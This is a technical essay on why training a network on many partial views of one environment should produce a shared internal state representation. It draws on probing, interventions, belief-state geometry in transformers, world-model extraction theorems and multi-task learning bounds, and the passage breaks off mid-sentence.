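# Why training on many partial views of one environment should produce a shared internal representation of its state

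## One hidden state, many partial views

Multi-task training fits one neural network to several tasks at the same time. Often the correct answers to all of those tasks depend on the same underlying facts, which the network never receives. For example, a network might be trained to continue lists of board game moves without being given the board positions, or trained on travel writing without being given the cities' coordinates. According to an argument that goes back at least to the 1990s, such a network should end up encoding the underlying facts once and using that encoding for every task, rather than storing separate answers or rules for each kind of question. The difference matters most on inputs unlike the training data. It also matters to researchers who examine a network's internals, because they can look for a single encoding.

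The *latent state* is the set of hidden facts about the environment. A *view*, or task, is a question or data stream whose answer or contents are a function of some or all of the latent state.

An object starts in the centre cell of a grid with three rows and three columns. Someone moves it up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The network receives the list of moves and one of three questions: which row the object is in (counting from the top), which column it is in (counting from the left), or how many steps it is from the top-left corner. The latent state is which of the nine cells the object is in. The row and the column are each a partial view of that state, and the distance, $(\text{row}-1)+(\text{column}-1)$, depends on both. No training example names the cell.

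Park (2026) describes this arrangement in general form in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. A world is a set of entities, each with hidden attributes $z$. A task $T_k$ takes the attributes of one or more entities and returns an answer, $y = T_k(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. The network receives only the entities' names and the answers.

Goals can take the place of questions. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that takes a goal as one of its inputs and chooses an agent's actions. If the object on the grid were a robot, the right moves for "go to the top row" and "go to the corner" would both depend on which cell the robot is in.

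### Three ways to fit the answers

A *lookup table* stores an answer for each input separately and reuses nothing. There are 1,024 lists of five moves, so a table that answers three questions about each list needs 3,072 entries for that length alone.

A *heuristic* is a local rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without computing the whole state. For example, if the last two moves were both "up", the object is in the top row, whatever came before. Another heuristic is to subtract the number of "down" moves from the number of "up" moves and shift the starting row by the difference. This works as long as the object never hits the top or bottom wall.

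A *shared state representation* is one internal encoding of the cell from which the computations for all three questions read.

A large enough network could fit the training data in any of these ways, so we need new inputs to tell which one it uses. The table has no entry for a list longer than any in training. The counting rule gives the wrong answer for "up, up, down", because the second "up" hits the wall. The object finishes in the middle row, but counting puts it in the top row.

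Neither test can distinguish a shared encoding from three complete but separate encodings, one per question. That requires teaching the network a new fact through one view and testing whether it can use that fact in another. Suppose the move lists gain a new word, "hop", which shifts the object one cell down and one to the right, and further training includes "hop" only in row and column questions. If the encoding is shared, the network should also get the distance right for lists that contain "hop", which there is no reason to expect if the encodings are separate. Park ran a test of this type by adding invented cities to a network that had learned seven geometric tasks about real ones. Failure on such a test is harder to interpret than success, because the encoding may be split, or it may be shared and the further training may have failed to add the new fact to it.

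Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy that runs from memorised fragments through shallow heuristics to compact internal structures, and argue that all of these coexist in a single language model. On their account, the question of whether a network has a representation or only a collection of fragments and heuristics may have no single answer, and it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task.

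### Looking inside the network

Accurate predictions alone don't establish that a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model in terms of a network's internals.

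*Activations* are the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes one input. Unlike the *weights*, which are learned in training and then stay fixed, activations change with the input. The activations at each layer form a vector $h$, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from $h$. For the grid, they would run the network on many move lists, record $h$ each time, and fit a formula such as $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ to the true row. If the formula also predicts the row for lists not used to fit it, the row is decodable from that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

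A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The researchers trained the probe to extract the information, and the network's later layers may not do the same. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the activations are split into two blocks. One block encodes the state perfectly, but every later layer reads only from the other. A probe would recover the state even though the encoding has no effect on the network's output.

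A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the target, and a flexible enough probe can score well on noise (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). One standard check is to fit the same probe to random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. Another is to try the probe on the raw input. This second check matters a good deal when the data are partial views, because of a theorem by Floris Takens that Li and colleagues mention. If a system has $n$ hidden dimensions and we record a single number from it at each time step, then under mild conditions a window of $2n+1$ successive readings already contains a smooth copy of the full hidden state. Someone who found such a copy inside a trained network could easily attribute it to training when it was already in the input data.

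*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode from its activations. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count between one and ten objects, which it did with 100% accuracy. The network divides an image into patches and carries one vector per patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. In the final layers, a probe on a single patch that contained an object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet replacing that patch's activations with activations from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes on object patches recovered the count poorly, but copying one such patch's activations from a two-object image into the run for a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern appeared across 20 image pairs,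 but all the tests used one network and very plain synthetic images, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are.

Their copying of activations is a *causal intervention*, which means editing internal activations and then checking whether the outputs change as the edited state implies. Another kind of edit removes information. If $w$ is the direction along which a probe reads a property, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$ deletes the component of $h$ along $w$. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output after such a deletion doesn't prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

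Interventions can also test whether the encoding is shared. Suppose researchers edit the activations so that the encoded row changes from 2 to 3. If the model uses one encoding to answer all three questions, the row and distance answers should both rise by one and the column answer should stay the same. If only the row answer changes, the model is computing the distance from something else.

Comparing two networks takes a different tool. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the geometry of two sets of activations is. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, put the activations in the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version of the score is then

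$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either set of activations, or rescaling all of it by one factor, leaves the score unchanged. Two networks that both lay out the nine cells as a square grid score 1 even if one grid is tilted.

Raw CKA scores can overstate how similar two networks' representations are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated sets of activations score above zero, by an amount that grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Many studies also report the best score over all pairs of layers, which inflates the result further for deep networks. Even a high CKA score, like a successful probe, is no evidence that either network uses the geometry being measured.

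### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean either an encoding of the current state or a model of how actions change the state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates the two. The state $S_t$ is a compact encoding of the world at time $t$, and the dynamics are a function $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$ that gives the next state after action $A_t$. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the dynamics as the core of a world model. Li and colleagues require only the state encoding and leave the effects of actions to future work.

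On the grid, an encoding of "middle row, left column" is a world model in the state sense. A rule that says moving "up" from that cell leads to "top row, left column" is part of a world model in the dynamics sense. A network trained on photographs of the grid, but no move lists, could have the encoding without the rule. The argument about shared representations concerns state encodings, and evidence for a state encoding doesn't by itself show that a network can predict the result of an action.

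### The argument in five premises

The argument needs five premises, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. *The views depend on one latent state.* On the grid this is true by construction. For text and images from the open world it is an assumption, and a view may also contain information that the others lack.

2. *Together, the views require most of that state.* A network that only ever has to give the row can ignore every "left" and "right". *Task diversity* is how far a set of tasks, taken together, depends on every part of the latent state. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats it as the key factor in whether networks converge on a shared representation.

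3. *Encoding the state once is cheaper than encoding it per task.* The relevant cost is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a model plus the data given that model. The saving comes from overlap between tasks. The row and column questions have no part of the state in common, so a network that learns only those two gains nothing by merging their encodings. Once the distance question joins them, a network that shares nothing has to track the row twice and the column twice.

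4. *Training favours the cheaper solution.* The training data can't enforce this, because a lookup table fits them just as well. It has to come from *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

5. *What results is a common form that the network uses.* Separately trained networks should arrive at similar encodings, and each network's computations for its several tasks should read from its encoding. CKA bears on the similarity, and interventions bear on the use.

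The idea that jointly learned tasks share internal features is much older than large language models. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997), who credits work from 1990 onwards, trained small networks in which one hidden layer fed several outputs. One experiment used a pair of tasks constructed so that networks trained on the first alone were equally likely to learn hidden representation A or B, and networks trained on the second alone were equally likely to learn A or C. Networks trained on both usually learned A for both. But when Caruana made the first task strongly favour B, the networks usually learned C for the second, even though the second task alone had no preference between A and C and both tasks could still have shared A.

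Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, put forward the best-known modern version, the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. They conjecture that fewer representations are competent for $N$ tasks than for any smaller number of tasks, so networks that learn more tasks should have fewer possible solutions. Part of this follows from logic alone. If $R_k$ is the set of representations good enough for task $k$, a network competent at every task must have a representation in $R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_N$, and adding a task can never enlarge that set. But the set can still include representations that encode every task separately, and even a small set can have very different members. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, and Huh and colleagues offer a second conjecture, that deep networks are biased towards simple fits and that the bias is stronger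 in larger networks. This is the premise about training again, so the argument still depends on it.

Their mathematical argument holds strictly only when each view preserves all the information in the underlying state. They also allow that shortcuts may serve a narrow, special-purpose system better than a representation of reality.

Their main new evidence came from comparing image networks with language networks. The better a language network modelled text, the more closely it matched image networks in which items it represented as similar, although the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Later measurements weaken the case. Gröger and colleagues found that, after correcting for network width and depth, agreement in overall geometry largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are near neighbours survived. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a larger test, found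 that image and language networks come close to agreeing on coarse groupings but agree less on the fine ordering within a class. These results count against the strong reading of the fifth premise, on which separately trained networks converge on one form. They are much weaker evidence against sharing inside a single network, because it could compute all its answers from one encoding of the state even if every other network arranged its encoding differently.

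## How much of the state a set of tasks requires

Training on many views can push a network towards encoding the whole latent state only if the views, taken together, depend on the whole of it. For a small environment, anyone can check this by hand. Call two states *equivalent* under the tasks $T_1, \dots, T_K$ if every task has the same answer in both:

$$s \sim s' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad T_k(s) = T_k(s') \text{ for every } k.$$

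This relation divides the states into classes. A network that computes its answers from an encoding gives the same answers for any two states with the same code. The encoding can therefore give equivalent states the same code without causing errors, but states in different classes need different codes, so the minimum number of codes is the number of classes.

On the three-by-three grid, write each cell as (row, column), and suppose at first that the only question is the distance from the top-left corner. The answers run from 0 to 4, so the nine cells fall into five classes. Further questions split them:

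| Questions | Classes | Cells still merged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 | (1,2) with (2,1); (1,3) with (2,2) and (3,1); (2,3) with (3,2) |
| Distance, and whether the object is in the top row | 7 | (2,2) with (3,1); (2,3) with (3,2) |
| Distance, and the exact row | 9 | None |

Once the row and the distance are known, the column question adds nothing, because the column equals the distance minus the row plus 2. The number of tasks therefore doesn't measure their diversity, since a thousand different questions about the row would separate the states into at most three classes.

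The requirement can grow if the network has to keep answering as new moves arrive. Cells (1,2) and (2,1) are both one step from the corner. After one more "up", the object in (2,1) reaches the corner, while the object in (1,2) hits the wall and stays where it is. A network that had merged the two cells would get one of the answers wrong. The same reasoning separates every other pair, although it takes two "up" moves to tell (2,2) from (3,1) or (2,3) from (3,2). So the distance question alone, asked after every move, requires all nine cells. The row question still needs only three classes, however long the list of moves gets, because the new row depends only on the old row and the move.

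This stricter requirement applies to a network that carries a summary forward and discards the moves, as a recurrent network does. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back over the whole list of moves at each step, so the counting argument does not imply that it must keep a summary.

### When the state has to be inferred

So far, the moves have determined which cell the object is in. If the starting cell is unknown, the most a network can compute is a probability for each cell. Together, these probabilities are called a *belief state*. Suppose the three rows are equally likely at the start. After one "up", the object is in the top row with probability 2/3 and in the middle row with probability 1/3. After a second "up", it is certainly in the top row.

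The standard setting for belief states is a *hidden Markov model*, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the system, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer with belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, who then sees $x$ should update to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

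where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and the formula is Bayes' rule.

A predictor may have to keep two beliefs apart even when they give the same prediction for the next token. For example, suppose a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "0, 1" can work out that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "1, 0" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds for the next token, but for the token after that, the first observer can be certain of a 0, while the second should expect a 1 with probability 3/4. A predictor that merged the two histories would predict the next token equally well but the following one less well.

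Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this process as an example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They conclude more generally that optimal prediction requires distinguishing all histories that imply different probabilities for the entire future, even if training only scores the next token. This is the equivalence relation from the grid, with histories in place of cells and all possible futures in place of the questions. They note that the result is firm for recurrent networks but much less obvious for transformers.

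Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh had turned the same idea into a definition of state in 2001. In their *predictive state representations*, a *test* is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is defined as the list of predictions for a few core tests, from which all other predictions follow. Suppose a sensor on the grid reports only whether the object is in the top row. Two core tests are "move left, then see top row" and "move up, then see top row". After one "up" from an unknown start, their predictions are 2/3 and 1. Moving left doesn't change the row, so the first prediction is the probability that the object is in the top row, and the second is the probability that it is in the top or middle row. Together they give the whole belief about the row, which is 2/3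 for the top, 1/3 for the middle and 0 for the bottom.

Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that an environment with $n$ hidden states needs at most $n$ core tests. A network that has to get enough predictions right must encode the equivalent of the hidden state, in whatever coordinates it uses, even though it never observes that state. It doesn't have to distinguish between hidden states when the difference affects no prediction.

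### Belief states inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and their co-authors also tested whether trained transformers represent belief states. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in its input, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. The researchers trained small transformers on tokens from known hidden Markov models, computed the correct belief for every input, and fitted a linear probe from the residual stream to that belief. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The probe recovered this fractal from a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

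In Mess3, beliefs and next-token odds determine each other, so tests on it can't show whether a network tracks beliefs or only the odds. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's encoded beliefs followed distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.95) and distances between next-token odds much less well (0.31). No single layer held the whole geometry, so the probe found it only after the researchers joined the activations of all layers.

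A network can predict well without encoding beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights set by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves the three-bit task perfectly without such an encoding. The linear encoding in the trained networks is therefore a result of training, not a requirement of the task. The 2024 study also included no causal interventions, so it doesn't show whether the networks used the beliefs.

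A full belief can also be much larger than the task needs. If the latent state has $N$ parts with three values each, a belief over all combinations takes $3^N - 1$ numbers, while a separate belief about each part takes only $2N$. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove that the separate beliefs lose no information if the parts start out independent and stay independent once the tokens are known. They trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes, without marking the five parts in the data. The full belief varies in 242 dimensions and the separate beliefs in 10. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations, while a full joint encoding would have needed 135. The five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

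They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the parts depend on each other, so the shorter representation is no longer accurate. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first and more later in training. So for part of training, a network can encode less of the state than its task requires.

A predictor can sometimes track two parts of an environment separately even when they influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents, each of which reacts to the other's outputs. If the beliefs about the two agents start out uncorrelated, a predictor can track them separately for ever without loss. Linear probes recovered each belief with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different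 sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. Some other processes resisted this kind of editing. Ehrlich and colleagues also found that coarse-graining the data, so that the network sees less detail about what the agents do, can break the separation and force a larger encoding.

All of these networks were trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026) instead prompted six ordinary open-weight language models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief into the activations moved the predictions towards what that belief implied, while writing in a random belief didn't have this effect.

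This is good evidence that belief states aren't limited to toy networks, but the models may have been using something simpler. The main model tested typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that looks only at the last three to five tokens. The next token's probabilities are also a linear function of the belief, so editing the belief changes them too. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the encoded belief affects predictions further ahead.

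The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write while steering its activations at each token along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but occasionally moved to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the correct belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction from the words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to having learned how one direction follows another, and the gap disappeared on stretches of text before the first switch, where that knowledge is useless.

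### Regulators, games and value functions

An agent that acts doesn't have to predict everything, so it might need to represent less of the environment's state. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" doesn't rule this out, because its theorem is much weaker than its title. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted that policy as a model, with the action for each state standing in for the state. But the policy can be constant, so a thermostat that is always off in a building that never gets cold would count as a model of the building.

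In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair that changes the order of events. The regulator first receives data about the system and must store whatever it will need in a memory. It then learns which game it will play, meaning which outcomes count as good. Suppose two sets of data support different beliefs about the system, and the best moves under those beliefs differ in at least one possible game. If both sets of data led to the same memory, the regulator would have to play that game the same way in both cases, and in one of them it would do worse than it could have. The two sets of data must therefore lead to different memories. If the games are varied enough to distinguish every pair of beliefs in this way, the memory must carry the whole belief state.

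The logic is the same as on the grid, with games as the tasks, but the timing of the question matters for neural networks too. A network that reads the question before the moves can track only the row if that is all it will need. If the question comes last, anything the network has worked out by then has to serve all three questions. A transformer can again avoid this, because it can go back to the raw moves after reading the question. Wentworth's result also sets only a minimum on what the memory must hold, so a memory that stored the row in three separate places would satisfy it.

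Christopher Grimm and colleagues did something similar for planning in 2020. A planning agent typically uses a *value function* $v$, which scores each state by how much future reward to expect from it. When the agent considers action $a$ in state $s$, its model of the dynamics affects the result only through the expected reward and the expected value of the next state,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s').$$

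Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if both give the same one-step updates for all of them. If the only value function is a $v$ that is 1 in the top row of the grid and 0 elsewhere, the model needs only the right probability that the next cell is in the top row, and it can be completely wrong about columns. Each further value function adds one linear constraint on the nine probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which already have to sum to 1. Eight suitably independent value functions, with policies that try every action, leave only the true dynamics. With fewer, a range of models that are wrong about the environment still give the agent all the updates it needs.

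### Reading an environment off an agent's choices

The results on regulators and value functions assume that an agent has a memory or model and describe what it must contain. Richens and colleagues start from the agent's competence instead. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic goal-conditioned policy.

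Here a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the middle cell, then be in the top row at the next step". The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth* $n$. A goal may also allow several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. An agent has *failure rate* $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability. With $\delta = 0.2$, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal at which the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time.

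Their first theorem states that anyone who can query such a policy with $n > 1$ can compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the grid is slippery and "up" from the middle cell works 70% of the time. Give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

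- move left first, then try "up" from the middle cell ten times and succeed *at most* $k$ times;
- move right first, then try "up" from the middle cell ten times and succeed *more than* $k$ times.

The agent can always return to the middle cell for another attempt, so its only real decision is the first move. That move shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely. For $k = 6$, "at most 6" has a probability of 35% and "more than 6" has 65%, so a good agent moves right. For $k = 7$, "at most 7" has 62%, so it moves left. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. With ten attempts the estimates come in steps of 0.1, so the exact match is a coincidence. An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ would switch at the same point, because it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 80% as likely as the better one, and for $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ it isn't.

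Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first move uses one, so this goal has depth 21. At that depth, with $\delta = 0.2$, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.16. At depth 201, the bound falls to 0.05. For any $\delta$ below 1, the estimate can be arbitrarily accurate if the agent can handle deep enough goals. However, an agent can ignore rare transitions and still satisfy the bound, because estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand transition as zero gives an absolute error of only 0.001.

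At depth 1 the formula breaks down, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method would work. Their second theorem concerns myopic agents, which are optimal for every goal about the next step but not competent at longer goals. Such an agent's policy is not enough to bound any transition probability. To reach the top row on the next move, the agent needs to know only which action has the best chance. If all actions have the same chance, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent can choose well without a model of the dynamics. An agent needs a model for long sequences of sub-goals, in which probabilities multiply and their sizes start to matter.

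They also tried the extraction on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals that used 10 repetitions to 0.031 with 200 or more. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data, so the experiment tests how well the method reads out a model known to be there, not whether an agent built without one develops one.

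*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2, it could flip a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The agent may also have an incomplete view of the state. The result holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually complete all its attempts without ever knowing where it is.

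Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If all states look the same, optimal behaviour for such goals doesn't depend on the dynamics. The policy in the extension's proof ignores its observations, so the proof doesn't show that competent agents must infer the hidden state. In the original theorem, the agent could see the state and had no need to infer it. Neither version, then, gives any reason to expect a belief state. Both are about models of the environment's dynamics, and an agent can satisfy either one without learning to encode the current state.

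### Why a lookup table would also qualify

The theorems show that someone can recover information about the environment from the agent's behaviour. Their more basic limitation is that the agent may not store this information in a single shared representation.

A lookup table illustrates the difference. The slippery grid has 9 cells, 4 actions and 9 possible next cells, so it has 324 transition probabilities. With ten attempts per goal, the extraction method needs 11 goals for each probability (one for each $k$ from 0 to 10), or 3,564 in total. An agent could store the right first move for each of these goals in a table and use a simple routine to return to a given cell. This agent would pass every query, and the method would recover all 324 probabilities to within the guaranteed error. Yet no entry in the table contains a probability, and no two goals share an entry. Richens and colleagues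 emphasise that their proof needs competence on only a small set of goals like this one, which makes the theorem stronger but also means that a small table is enough to satisfy it.

Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. But each run of the agent deals with one goal and produces one choice, and the extraction method combines many runs to form its estimate. In any single run, the activations need only encode which of two outcomes is more likely. The information could equally be scattered across the weights, as it is in the table.

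The transformer experiments are better evidence on this point, since their probes and interventions found whole belief states in the activations of single runs. But those networks were trained only to predict the next token, so the experiments don't show what happens when a network has several tasks and could keep a separate copy of the state for each.

A table covering a broad range of goals would be too large for any network. Cifuentes counts the goals of depth $n$ that offer just two alternatives, and finds that their number grows roughly as $2^{2n|S||A|}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid at depth 3, that is about $2^{216}$, or $10^{65}$, compared with 324 transition probabilities. But there are many designs between a complete table and a single shared model, such as a separate partial model for each family of goals, and many of these could fit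 in a network. They could all produce the same behaviour, so the case for the single model has to rest on description length and on what training actually finds.

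## What multi-task learning theory proves about shared features

Sharing features can save training examples as well as space. If several tasks depend on the same hidden facts, the examples for each task also carry information useful for the others.

Caruana measured the effect with small networks that learned to steer from a 32-pixel strip showing a simulated road. Some networks learned only the steering direction. Another also learned to predict eight other quantities from the same images, such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's left edge, which the simulator could compute from its internal variables. The network with nine tasks had a steering error 16% lower than the best single-task network and 28% lower than the single-task average, although it saw no extra images. The advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled the values of the extra quantities among the images,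 so it had come from the information in those values rather than from having more outputs.

Averaging is part of the explanation. If two tasks depend on the same feature and their training answers contain independent errors, a network that learns one feature for both can average out some of them. Theorists have worked out how many training examples this saves.

### A common feature map

In the standard model, the answer to task $t$ is $f_t(h(x))$. The *feature map* $h$, shared by all tasks, turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. Each task has its own function $f_t$, which is usually simple, often a weighted sum of the features.

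On the grid, $x$ is the list of moves and $h$ could return $z = (\text{row}-1,\ \text{column}-1)$. The row is then $z_1 + 1$, the column is $z_2 + 1$, and the distance from the corner is $z_1 + z_2$. All the difficult computation, such as tracking walls, happens in $h$.

Given $n$ examples of each of $T$ tasks, the learner chooses $h$ and all the task functions together to minimise the average training error,

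$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f_t(h(x_{ti})),\, y_{ti}\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

### What each task pays

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave the first general analysis. In one of Baxter's theorems, the feature map is a neural network with $W$ adjustable weights, and each task adds $k+1$ weights of its own, one per feature plus an offset. Suppose the number of examples per task satisfies

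$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\left(k+1+\frac{W}{T}\right)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right],$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $k$, $W$ or $T$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error averaged over the tasks exceeds the average training error by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever weights the learner picks. (The theorem assumes squared error and bounded weights.)

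The tasks split the cost of the feature map, $W$, between them, but each pays the full cost of its own $k+1$ weights. Take a feature map with 10,000 weights and 19 features, so that each task has 20 weights of its own. Leaving out the constant, the logarithms and the small last term, the requirement is $20 + 10{,}000/T$ examples per task:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Total with shared features | Total with separate features |
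|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,020 | 10,020 | 10,020 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,200 | 100,200 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 | 1,002,000 |

Only the ratios are meaningful here, because the constant could be large. With 100 tasks, sharing cuts the total number of examples by a factor of about 84. Each task then needs 120 examples, compared with 20 if the right features were already known.

Both totals are upper bounds, which weakens the comparison because separate learning might need far fewer examples than its bound allows. Baxter partly addressed this problem by proving that, for networks whose units and outputs take only two values, the number of examples needed in the worst case has nearly the same form as the upper bound.

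Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, compared learning shared features with a limit on what separate learning can achieve. In their example, each task is to tell which side of a plane a point lies on in $d$-dimensional space. The directions that define the planes all lie in one unknown $k$-dimensional subspace. A method that learns each task alone, with no built-in preference for any direction, must misclassify about 30% of points if it has only a tenth as many examples as dimensions. With enough tasks, the error bound for shared features depends on $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per task, and not on $d$. The advantage shrinks as $k$ approaches $d$, and Maurer and colleagues conclude that sharing isn't worth the extra computation when the data are already low-dimensional.

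### Features for new tasks

Learned features should also help with tasks outside the training set. Baxter proved that they do if the new tasks are drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, but the theorem requires a number of training tasks proportional to $W$. In the example above, that means some multiple of 10,000 tasks. Baxter suspected that this requirement was far too strict. In an earlier experiment, features with several hundred thousand weights, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

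In the analysis by Maurer and colleagues, the error from learning features for new tasks falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks, however many examples each training task has. They show why with an extreme case in which each task has only one possible example. A thousand copies of that example teach the learner no more than one copy, so only more tasks can help.

To do better, theorists had to assume something about how the tasks relate to each other. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assumed that the training tasks cover all the directions in feature space. For linear features and a new task with $m$ examples, they bounded the average excess error, up to constants and logarithms, by

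$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd}{nT} + \frac{k}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. Learning the new task alone gives $\sigma^2 d/m$. With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 features, 100 training tasks of 10,000 examples each and 1,000 examples of the new task, the shared features give $0.02\,\sigma^2$ and learning alone gives $\sigma^2$. All $nT$ training examples now count towards the features.

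More recent work finds a similar split in the number of examples needed in other settings. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) studies tasks that arrive one after another. For linear features, its method needs about $(kT + dk^3)/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, so each further task adds about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, while the term containing $d$ does not grow with the number of tasks.

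### Task diversity in the linear case

Suppose the answer to task $t$ is a weighted sum of the features, $w_t^\top z$ with $z = h(x)$. The tasks are *diverse* if their weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_T$ span the whole $k$-dimensional feature space. Equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the matrix

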